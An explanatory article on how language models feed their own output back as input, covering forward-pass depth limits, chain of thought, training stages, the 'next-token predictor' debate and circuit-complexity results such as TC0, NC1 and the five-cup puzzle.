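# How language models change what they can do by reading their own output

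## How a language model's output becomes its input

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A small program around the network turns these probabilities into an answer. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The program repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, until the answer is complete. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, or the generation loop.

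A language model reads everything it writes, because each new piece of output is added to its input. This matters more when the model writes out its working before an answer than when it writes a letter or a summary, since later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Some researchers argue that this loop gives models abilities that no single run of the network could have. Others doubt that the written working contributes much to the answer. Their disagreement depends on what the network can do in one run and what it can carry over to the next.

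### One turn of the loop

The pieces of text are tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a token as generally smaller than a word and larger than a character, with "re", "run", "the" and a comma as examples. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 100,000, though some are larger. DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 129,280, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

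Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, traces one turn of the generation loop using the prompt "Every effort moves you". A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The network then runs once over the whole list, in what is called a forward pass, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. The loop uses only the scores at the last position, because only those concern what comes after the prompt.

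A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens and a high one spreads it out. The program can then take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. Suppose the choice falls on a comma. The next pass receives "Every effort moves you," with the comma, and produces scores for whatever follows it.

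The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-text token, when the answer reaches a length limit, or when an outside rule cuts it off. The text also has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. DeepSeek reports a window of one million tokens for V4. As the loop runs, the text grows, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

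### What happens inside a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The number of layers is fixed by the design and is the same for every input. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 61 layers in its larger version, Pro, and 43 in its smaller version, Flash. Before the first layer, the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in Pro). Each layer takes one vector per position and produces a new one for each. The network then uses the final layer's vector at the last position to score each possible next token.

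Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer compares that position's vector with a "key" from every position up to and including its own, which gives a score for each pair. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each position's "value", a transformed copy of its vector, by its weight and adds up the results. In a sentence about Anna and her brother, the position of a later "she" can draw mostly on the position of "Anna". After attention, the layer's feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

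Krishnamurthy's notation makes the direction of travel visible. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector that layer ℓ produces at position t, then

h(ℓ, t) = g_ℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

for as many earlier positions as the window holds. Every term on the right belongs to layer ℓ−1. A layer gets its material from the layer directly below it, at the same position or an earlier one, and from nowhere else. On a diagram with layers stacked upward and text running to the right, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the hidden paths as going only "up" or "right".

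If layer 50 works out something useful at position 200, layer 51 can use it there and at every later position. Layer 3 at position 201 cannot, even though it runs afterwards and the result is in memory. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out this waste in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. A late result can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it down. The model uses the top layer's output to choose a token, which becomes the first layer's input on the next pass. Little information gets through this way, because one choice among 129,280 tokens carries a little under 17 bits, while the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers.

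Software for running language models stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache, so each new pass has to run the network only on the newest token. This saves time but adds no steps to the calculation, because earlier positions never depend on later ones and the network would otherwise just compute the same numbers again. Later passes use a key stored at layer 40 only at layer 40, never at layer 1, so the cache does not give the model a second way to return results to its earlier layers. As Raschka points out, the model still has to wait for the current token before it can produce the next.

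### Depth

The stack of layers limits depth, the number of steps in a calculation that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Counting the spoiled ballots in a thousand boxes has little depth, since a thousand helpers can each count one box and add up their totals at the end. Following a trail of forwarding addresses has a lot of depth, since each address can only be found by going to the one before it, and extra helpers can't speed that up.

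A forward pass does many operations in parallel but relatively few in sequence. The number of layers is only a rough measure of how many steps happen in sequence, because each layer contains several smaller steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted simple operations such as adding two numbers. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion weights, they found that the longest chain of such operations in one pass is at most 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text changes this bound by only 20. A question that is twice as long therefore gives the model about twice as many positions to process in parallel, but almost no extra steps in sequence.

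Fan and colleagues tested how this affects performance on a simple tracking problem. A network read a list of 100 random moves on a small grid (step forward, turn left, turn right) and had to work out where the walker ended up. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. A modified one, whose lower layers could read the higher-layer results of earlier positions, reached 100%. The result fits their explanation that a transformer can store the walker's position but has to move it up a layer with every update, so it eventually runs out of layers. One experiment with 10,000 training sequences does not establish a hard limit, which would require a formal proof.

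Writing tokens relaxes the limit that a model's number of layers places on serial computation. The model runs each written token through all its layers again, so the number of possible serial steps grows with the number of tokens written, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

### Five cups

A puzzle with cups makes the difference concrete. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Somebody rearranges them *n* times, and the model, which gets the list of moves as text, must name the final order. Swaps of two cups are enough for the purpose, because any rearrangement is a series of swaps. Take three of them:

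| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap places 1 and 5 | A E C D B |

Suppose first that the model must answer at once, so the network has to work out AECDB from the three moves before the model writes anything. It could handle one move per layer, or it could merge moves, since two moves in a row amount to one larger move. The first two swaps together send the cup in place 1 to place 5, the cup in place 2 to place 1 and the cup in place 5 to place 2. The third swap brings the cup from place 1 back to place 1 and leaves B in place 5 and E in place 2. Merging saves time on long lists because the network can merge many pairs at once, so eight moves take three rounds and about a thousand take ten.

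In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on this kind of problem and examined how they solved it. They found that the models had learned to merge, and found no sign of the move-by-move method. Some models used a variant that first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. Merging can handle fairly long sequences, but the number of rounds still rises with *n*, while the number of layers stays fixed.

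If the model writes the order after each move, as in the right-hand column of the table, no pass has to handle more than one swap, however long the list is. To produce each new line, the model has to find the latest order and the next move, then copy out the five letters with two of them exchanged. This makes the output longer, by at least five tokens per move if each letter is a token. The model also has to keep its place in the list, which is a task in itself. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses this written form for five objects, and includes a harder version in which nine out of ten moves repeat the one before.

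Researchers have used this puzzle and similar ones for years. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, pose it with numbered balls and show that the same structure appears in following a chess game, running a computer program and tracking who holds what in a story. BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of hard test questions, has a section called Tracking Shuffled Objects. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a task in which people trade objects in pairs and the model must say who ends up with what. In *Statler* (2023), GPT-3 played a game with three cups and a ball, either naming only the ball's final place or also giving its place after every swap.

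The example uses five cups because the task can be easier with fewer. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so nobody needs to follow the individual moves. Liu and Lee (2026) note in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that their proof of difficulty holds for five or more objects, and that smaller versions may have shortcuts.

### Chain of thought and the stages of training

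The text a model writes between a question and its answer is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined the term as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to the "scratchpads" of 2021 and reports that the method raised scores on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, from 16% to 47%.

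Many newer models write a chain of thought without any examples in the prompt because their developers have trained them to. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Olmo 3 is a model whose developers published their data and code as well as the weights. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text in the main part of this stage and mixed some written-out reasoning into the later part (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so even a base model may have seen many chains of thought.

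In the next stage, supervised tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. If the responses contain worked steps, the model learns to write worked steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If a question has an objectively verifiable solution, the score may instead come from checking the result, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model something new or mainly brings out what it could already do.

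Ettinger and colleagues went through these stages in order, adding a round of training on preferred and rejected answers before the reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a more recent model. From one base model, the Olmo team made a "Think" version that writes a long chain before answering and an "Instruct" version that answers directly. For the 32-billion-weight Think model, the base stage took about 47 days and the later stages about nine.

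### Two subjects with similar names

Model collapse also involves model-written text, but it happens through training. Researchers have observed that models get worse when each new model is trained on the output of the previous one. That text changes the later model's weights, whereas text in the generation loop changes only the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* adds that the collapse results assume developers throw away all their real data and train only on random samples of model output, which they do not do in practice. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, since the model does learn from text it wrote itself, but scores determine which of that text is reinforced.

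*Turning Trash into Treasure* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes token recycling, a method for making the loop run faster. At each step, the model gives some probability to tokens that the program doesn't choose, and the program stores the most probable of these as guesses for later. When a familiar token comes up again, the program joins several guesses into a sequence, which the model can check in one pass because the guessed tokens are already available as input. The program keeps the guesses that match what the model would have chosen. This makes generation about twice as fast and, apart from rare ties between tokens, doesn't change the text.

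## The argument that looping and tuning together change what models can do

The argument combines two facts about language models: they read their own output, and developers keep training them after the base stage. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. One forward pass has a bounded depth, which a longer question barely changes.
2. The generation loop removes that bound, because the steps in sequence can keep growing for as long as the model keeps writing.
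3. Next-token training on other people's text gives a model little direct reward for using the loop well.
4. Tuning on the model's own output does reward it.
5. A tuned model running in a loop therefore differs in kind from a network that answers in a single pass.

Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical. Anyone who knows a model's design can count the steps that must happen in order. The larger DeepSeek-V4 has 61 layers, so a chain that filled nearly all of its million-token window could go through about 61 million layers in sequence. The window still limits the number of steps, so "removes" is an idealisation. Whether the extra depth matters is a separate question, and the theorems on it mostly rely on a widely held but unproved belief that some problems need more depth as they get longer.

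Premises 3 and 4 can be tested only by experiment, because the training formulas define what each method rewards but not what models learn from it.

The conclusion needs some care, because a base model also runs in a loop whenever it generates text. If looping makes a difference in kind, the base model already has that difference. Tuning would explain why a model makes good use of depth it already had.

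### What each kind of training rewards

In next-token training, the network receives a text x_1, …, x_T that somebody else wrote, and the training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

−Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

When a model is trained on real text, its input at each position is the real text up to that point. If the model predicts a different word, that word never enters its input, so the model gains nothing by writing something down for later use. The online writer janus calls such training "consequence-blind" in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023).

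Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in a comment on that essay. One part of a model has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker part then has to output the eleventh, 89. The weaker part can add, but it can't work out Fibonacci numbers by itself. The stronger part could write 55.0000000000034, which encodes the ninth number, 34, in the decimal places, so that the weaker part only has to add 55 and 34. Next-token training would never produce this, because during training the weaker part reads the correct 55 from the data, whatever the stronger part wrote, and the extra decimals make the stronger part's own answer less accurate.

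In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole text y itself, and the training raises the expected value of its score R(y):

E_{y∼p_θ}[R(y)]

Now the model's choices determine what it reads next. Suppose it writes out the order of the five cups after every move and gets the final order right. In the simplest version of the method, training makes every token of that answer more likely, including the intermediate lines that only served as input to later passes.

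Supervised tuning counts as next-token training here, even though developers do it later, because it applies the same formula to responses that someone has supplied. Premise 4 therefore covers only reinforcement learning and other methods that score the model's own answers, which leaves out much of what people call tuning.

Premise 3 is worded "little direct reward" because next-token training does encourage some preparation. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so training also improves hidden results for later use. As janus points out, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although it doesn't need them to predict that the next word is "is". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked whether models compute such things specially for later use ("pre-caching") or whether the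 features that help now simply happen to help later ("breadcrumbs"). They trained models so that later errors could not change earlier computation, and in an artificial task this gave clear evidence of pre-caching. Neither process involves the loop, because the prepared results stay in the hidden layers, where they can only pass to higher layers or later positions.

Human text can also indirectly teach a model to use the loop. People write out long divisions and proofs because the steps help them, and a model that imitates these texts will also write steps. The premise is weaker still for newer base models, since their training data includes more and more text that other models wrote.

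### Where the parts of the argument come from

Stephen Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) explained the first two premises to a general audience. He wrote that ChatGPT's network has no internal loops and uses each artificial neuron only once per token. An ordinary computer sends results through the same components repeatedly. But he described ChatGPT's rereading of its own tokens as an "outer loop" and noted that every pass through it is visible in the text.

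Wolfram thought that, even with its outer loop, ChatGPT's lack of inner loops limited what it could compute, and he recommended that it use outside tools, such as his own company's software, for deep calculations. To illustrate the limit, he trained a small transformer to match brackets, which it did correctly only up to a certain length. This is weak evidence about depth, because checking brackets of a single type only takes counting, which a network can do in parallel. The failure probably reflects what the network learned in training more than what its layers allow. Wolfram also described tuning with human feedback as a remedy for long texts that "wander off", but did not link it to the loop.

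In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He took his surprise as a sign of his own naivety.

A reader replied that he had felt the same until he read a 2020 paper called *Transformers are RNNs*. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, feeds its earlier state back into itself. He argued that a transformer does something similar when each new token joins its input. It takes a fixed number of steps per token, he said, but its answer has no fixed length. The paper supports his argument less than he suggests. It describes a simplified form of attention in which each layer keeps a running total of earlier positions. Those totals stay in their own layer, like the entries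 in a KV cache, so they don't add depth as a written token does.

Others in the discussion doubted that such a narrow loop could carry much information. One compared it to writing down thoughts and rereading them, which is slower and cruder than the loops between neurons. Another participant replied that the model rereads its whole context each time and could reconstruct most of what it had worked out before. One practical tip from the exchange was not to ask a model to answer "Yes" or "No" before explaining, because the explanation then comes too late to help with the answer.

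Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) discuss a different loop in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. Active inference is a theory of the brain in which a creature reduces its prediction errors both by improving its picture of the world and by acting to make the world fit that picture. Kulveit and Hadshar apply this theory to GPT. Its outputs end up on web pages, in software and in people's plans, and some of the resulting text becomes training data for later models. They call this loop open because training happens only now and then and uses old data. It could close if, for example, models learned continuously or had live access to the internet.

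They predict, in a part they label speculative, that a tighter loop would make models more self-aware and pull the world towards the models' predictions. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people may repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next round of training will then reinforce whatever produced it. Kulveit again concluded in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models lack a tight loop between acting and seeing the effects. None of this supports premise 2, which is about what happens within a single answer while the weights stay fixed.

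### The dispute over "next-token predictor"

People who think language models are overrated often call them next-token predictors. The blog Aphyr, for example, describes the models as working "much like a phone autocomplete". Several essays in 2026 objected to the label for different reasons, none of which depends on the loop.

Kelsey Piper argues in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that almost all of the intelligent behaviour of language models comes from tuning, the training after the base stage. She is answering a 2025 article in *The Atlantic* by Tyler Austin Harper, who had written that language models only mimic. She asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented political history, whereas current chatbots answer the question. The comparison can't show that tuning accounts for almost all of the difference,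 because GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as she admits, so size could account for much of it. Part of her case also rests on instruction tuning, which usually trains a model to predict supplied responses. A commenter objected that a tuned model still predicts the next token and that almost all of its information was already in the base model.

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), without relying on tuning or looping, that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Brains may also learn largely by predicting the next sensory input. As evidence, he cites research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents its place in the line on spiral-shaped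 curves in six dimensions and rotates them to compare one count with another. This is good evidence that predicting a token can involve elaborate calculation, but it concerns a single pass through the model.

Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, comes closest to premise 4. He describes the generation loop accurately but draws no conclusions from it. He points out that training adjusts computation across long stretches of text, and that models plan ahead, for instance by preparing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. His "biggest point of all" is reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses, so a model ends up choosing tokens for their results. A reader replied that many of the models' weaknesses still reflect how much of their development was text prediction.

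Some of this disagreement comes from using one phrase for two things. A tuned model still produces a probability for each possible next token, so the commenter who answered Piper is right about the output. Reinforcement learning does change what the training rewards, so Boris is right about the goal. Neither point tells us what a model can do. The probability of any text y can be written as a product,

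P(y) = Π_t P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

and this holds whether a parrot, a mathematician or a computer wrote it. Producing text one token at a time therefore rules out no ability on its own. What matters is how much calculation goes into each factor and how much of it later factors can use, which brings the question back to depth and the loop.

### Three meanings of "more complex"

The claim that looping models show more complex behaviour may mean that they can solve a larger class of problems, that they complete longer tasks, or that their output stays varied over a long run. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

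The class of computable problems describes what a model could do with some setting of its weights as the input grows without limit. In the cups example, this means any number of moves, so handling fifty moves doesn't show that a model could handle any number. *LLMs and computation complexity*, an informal essay, counted total work instead and argued that producing *n* tokens takes roughly *n*² operations, so a model should fail at problems that need more. This argument assumes a limit on the length of the text, and a model allowed to write a longer chain gets more operations. It also leaves out depth, since a large amount of work can still be shallow if the network does it all in parallel.

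Longer tasks also require reliability. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and over a million for twenty. Each move follows from a simple rule, so a model that writes down its moves has little to compute at each step, but it has to avoid mistakes over many moves. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, argued over a study in which, by one reader's account, all the models tested had failed by eight discs. Another thought people would also make mistakes over thousands of moves.

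In practical tasks, a model can also get information from outside its own text. Piper describes Claude writing changes to a video game while she did other work. When the game crashed, Claude read a screenshot of the error message and fixed the fault. The error message gave Claude information about the effects of its earlier output that it could not have got by rereading its own text.

Variety in long-run output is separate from how much a model computes. Wolfram let GPT-2 continue a text by always taking the most probable word, and the result soon became confused and repetitive. Drawing words at random, with the temperature at 0.8, gave more varied text. The variety came from the random draws, and the network did no more computing per token than before. A machine that prints random letters would produce endless variety without solving anything. Long computation can also produce very little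 variety, as when a program calculates for a week and prints a single digit.

### What would count against the argument

Each premise could turn out to be wrong in its own way.

| Claim | Kind | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass has bounded depth | Mathematical | A count showing that the steps in sequence within a pass grow in proportion to the input |
| The loop removes the bound | Mathematical | A proof that written tokens carry too little for a transformer to continue a long serial calculation |
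| Next-token training gives little direct reward for using the loop | Empirical | Base models that choose tokens to help later steps, beyond what imitating their training text would explain |
| Tuning on the model's own output rewards using it | Empirical | Tuned models that gain no more from written steps than their base models do |
| A tuned, looping model differs in kind | Conclusion | Single-pass models that keep up on serial tasks however long the tasks become |

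A proof that shallow circuits can solve every serial task would also undermine the conclusion. One pass would still have bounded depth, but the bound would matter much less.

Premise 3 is hard to test because human texts often show people planning ahead. A base model may write a useful intermediate step only because a person would have written it there. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes a "unit test", a small task that shows whether a system acts to influence what it will encounter later. A commenter suggested using material, such as an invented language, so far from the training text that simple imitation could not explain the result.

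Five opposing views challenge the argument at different points:

- The gain stays on paper, because real models have finite windows and finite precision, and training may never find the weights that the theorems describe.
- The written text does no real work, because the model reaches its answer in its hidden layers and the steps merely accompany it.
- Tuning only selects abilities that the base model already had, and makes them appear more often.
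- Errors pile up, because a model that writes a mistake then reads it as input for everything that follows.
- Hidden states would be better to feed back than words, because choosing a single token throws away most of what the network has just computed.

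## What a transformer cannot compute in a single pass

A limit on depth matters only if some tasks need more depth than it allows. To find such tasks, researchers compare the transformer with a simpler device, the Boolean circuit, because complexity theorists have spent decades working out what circuits of a given depth can compute.

### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes in bits and outputs a bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that circuits are a good match for a transformer, which also works in parallel through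 a fixed number of layers.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Theorists sort problems by how quickly these circuits have to grow. In the classes below, a circuit's size may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They usually also require a simple program that can generate the circuit for any given length, because otherwise somebody could build the answers to an unsolvable problem into the circuits.

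| Class | Depth | Gates | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | AND, OR, NOT | Does a string of bits contain only 1s? |
| TC0 | Constant | AND, OR, NOT, majority | Are more than half of the bits 1s? |
| NC1 | Proportional to log *n* | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs each | What is the value of a logical formula such as (1 AND 0) OR 1? |
| P | No separate limit | Any of these | Given the description of any circuit and its inputs, what does it output? |

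P is better known as the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The logarithm in the NC1 row goes up by one each time *n* doubles, so it is about 10 for a thousand bits and 20 for a million. NC1 circuits are therefore shallow, but unlike TC0 circuits they get deeper as *n* grows.

Majority gates make it possible to count in constant depth. For example, a circuit can use them to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into a threshold gate, which tests whether at least *k* of the bits are 1s, or at most *k*. The first row of the circuit runs both tests for every *k*. A row of AND gates then combines each pair of results into a test for "exactly *k*", and an OR gate checks whether any odd *k* passed. A longer string needs more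 gates but no more rows. TC0 also includes multiplication, division and sorting, as Huang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. TC0 is larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits can't compute majority or parity. Nobody knows whether NC1, or even P, contains anything that TC0 doesn't.

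### Why one pass fits inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that TC0 circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can compute in one pass. Log precision means that each intermediate result has a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. That is enough to record a position in the text, but not to store a long text in a single vector.

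The proof replaces each part of a layer with gates:

1. The attention score for a pair of positions depends on two vectors, which together have *c* log *n* bits for some constant *c*. These bits can take only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* different values, so the circuit can use a lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible value and OR gates to collect the result. The table has depth 3, and the circuit looks up all pairs at once.
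2. For each position, the circuit adds up the *n* scores, because softmax divides by their total. Threshold gates can add *n* numbers in a constant depth, here called *a*.
3. The circuit divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at that position. This is another lookup of depth 3.
4. It adds up the *n* weighted vectors, again in depth *a*, which completes the attention average.
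5. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so a last lookup of depth 3 can replace it.

One layer therefore takes depth 9 + 2*a*. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes another 3, so *L* layers need a depth of

3 + *L*(9 + 2*a*)

For 61 layers this comes to 552 + 122*a*. The formula doesn't contain *n*, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

The proof treats the feed-forward network as a lookup table, which can hold any function of its input bits, so it covers networks far more capable than real ones. Improving the feed-forward network would therefore not remove the bound as long as the number of layers stayed fixed and the precision stayed logarithmic.

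Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from the parallel processing that makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text. Any equally parallel design would probably have a similar limit. In line with this, Merrill and colleagues later found that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba also fit inside TC0, even though these models pass a running state from one token to the next, which looks like serial computation.

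### Attention and precision

The bound changes with the assumptions about attention and precision. In hard attention, each head picks the position with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas the softmax attention of real models averages over all positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known bounds, including these:

| Attention | Bits of precision | One pass fits inside |
|---|---|---|
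| Hard, one position per head | Any number | AC0 |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Softmax | Proportional to log *n* | TC0 |

Averaging *n* numbers requires threshold gates if the numbers have enough bits to make the average meaningful, whereas picking one position does not. With a fixed number of bits, a network can't give equal attention to all positions in a long enough text, because the weight 1/*n* becomes too small to store.

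In their 2024 paper on serial problems, Li and colleagues proved the constant-precision bound for networks that round after every addition, as computer chips do. A running total then soon gets stuck, because adding a small number to a large one no longer changes it. For log precision with the same rounding, they proved the TC0 bound only for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and left it open for floating-point numbers, which real models use. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the network rounds only after adding everything up.

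Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so strictly speaking the AC0 bound applies to them. But it constrains them only when the text is long compared with what those bits can represent. Log precision allows more bits as the text grows, so it is the more cautious assumption for proving a limit.

### Five cups again

Merging moves in pairs solves the cup puzzle in about log *n* rounds. There are only 120 possible rearrangements, so a small circuit of fixed depth can merge any two of them, which places the puzzle in NC1. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the puzzle is also NC1-complete, which means a circuit of constant depth can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of moves that leaves the cups in an order that gives the answer.

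The main trick in his proof is to build an AND gate out of moves. Move *a* shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. Move *b* sends the cups in places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| *a* | E A B C D |
| *b* | A C E D B |
| Undo *a* | C E D B A |
| Undo *b* | D C A E B |

Suppose one bit decides whether *a* and its reversal appear in the list, and another bit decides the same for *b*. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel out and the cups end up where they started. The order changes only if both bits are 1, so the list computes the AND of the two bits.

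Together, the four moves send the cups through all five places in a single cycle, as *a* and *b* each do, so after the places are relabelled, the whole list can stand in for *a* or *b* in a larger AND. A NOT takes only one extra rearrangement at the end. Each level of gates makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit whose depth is proportional to log *n* becomes a list whose length is a power of *n*. With four cups or fewer, this nesting fails after a few levels because the combined moves return every cup to its starting place.

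If a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers could give the final order of the five cups in one pass, for lists of every length, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem a TC0 circuit could too. Together with Barrington's translation, that circuit would solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be equal. If they differ, no such transformer exists. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could still handle all lists up to some length, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which it would start to fail.

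Merrill and colleagues extended the result to chess by setting up a board on which a fixed series of twelve moves swaps two of five pieces. A model that could always work out the final position from the moves could therefore solve the cup puzzle. Their proof needs a notation that gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Ordinary chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

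A task can have as many possible states as the cups and still be much easier. For example, a dial might have 60 marks, with each move turning the pointer forward by some number of marks. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so a circuit can count how often each number occurs, multiply each number by its count, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 60. These steps are all in TC0, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that log-precision transformers of constant depth can do such sums.

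Merrill and colleagues used this 60-mark dial in their experiments because five cups also have 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, and tracking those alone is NC1-complete. They added a third task with 60 states, which combined a five-mark dial with the even-swap rearrangements of four cups. TC0 circuits can solve this task even though the order of the moves matters. But the transformers they trained needed more layers as the lists got longer, both for this task and for the five cups. A trained model's need for more layers on longer inputs is therefore weak evidence that a task lies outside TC0. Training may have missed a shallow solution, or transformers may not be able to express everything in TC0.

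### Parity

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity, which amounts to the cup puzzle with two cups. People often say the same of transformers in general. Hahn showed how to set a small share of the input bits so that they draw the attention of every head. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most a fixed number of the other bits, however long the string is. In a long string, most bits then have no effect on the output, but flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the network must get some strings wrong.

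The argument doesn't carry over to softmax attention, where every position gets some weight. For softmax attention, Hahn proved only that flipping one bit changes the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. As the string gets longer, the network's confidence in its answer falls, but it can still give the right answer a slightly higher probability. Hahn explained in a footnote that a stronger result would be hard to get, because a proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would separate TC0 from NC1, which theorists have been trying to do for decades.

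*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives an explicit design for a transformer that recognises parity perfectly. The network's confidence in its answers was low, as Hahn's result predicts. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, made its confidence high, but transformers still didn't learn the task well from examples. A softmax transformer with enough precision can therefore compute parity, although training may not find the solution. The popular claim that transformers cannot compute parity is true at constant precision, because such transformers can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

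### What is proved and what is conjectured

The conclusion that a transformer inside TC0 cannot solve the cup puzzle depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. If they were the same, circuits of constant depth could compute everything that circuits whose depth grows with log *n* can. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved that even one problem in P lies outside TC0.

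Existing proofs are far from settling this. Chen, Peng and Wu note in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that the best lower bounds for TC0 circuits of depth *d* have the form *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*d*)) wires, where *c* is a constant greater than 1. The exponent approaches 1 as the depth increases, so these bounds rule out only circuits with slightly more than *n* wires. That is too few to simulate even one attention layer, which takes about *n*².

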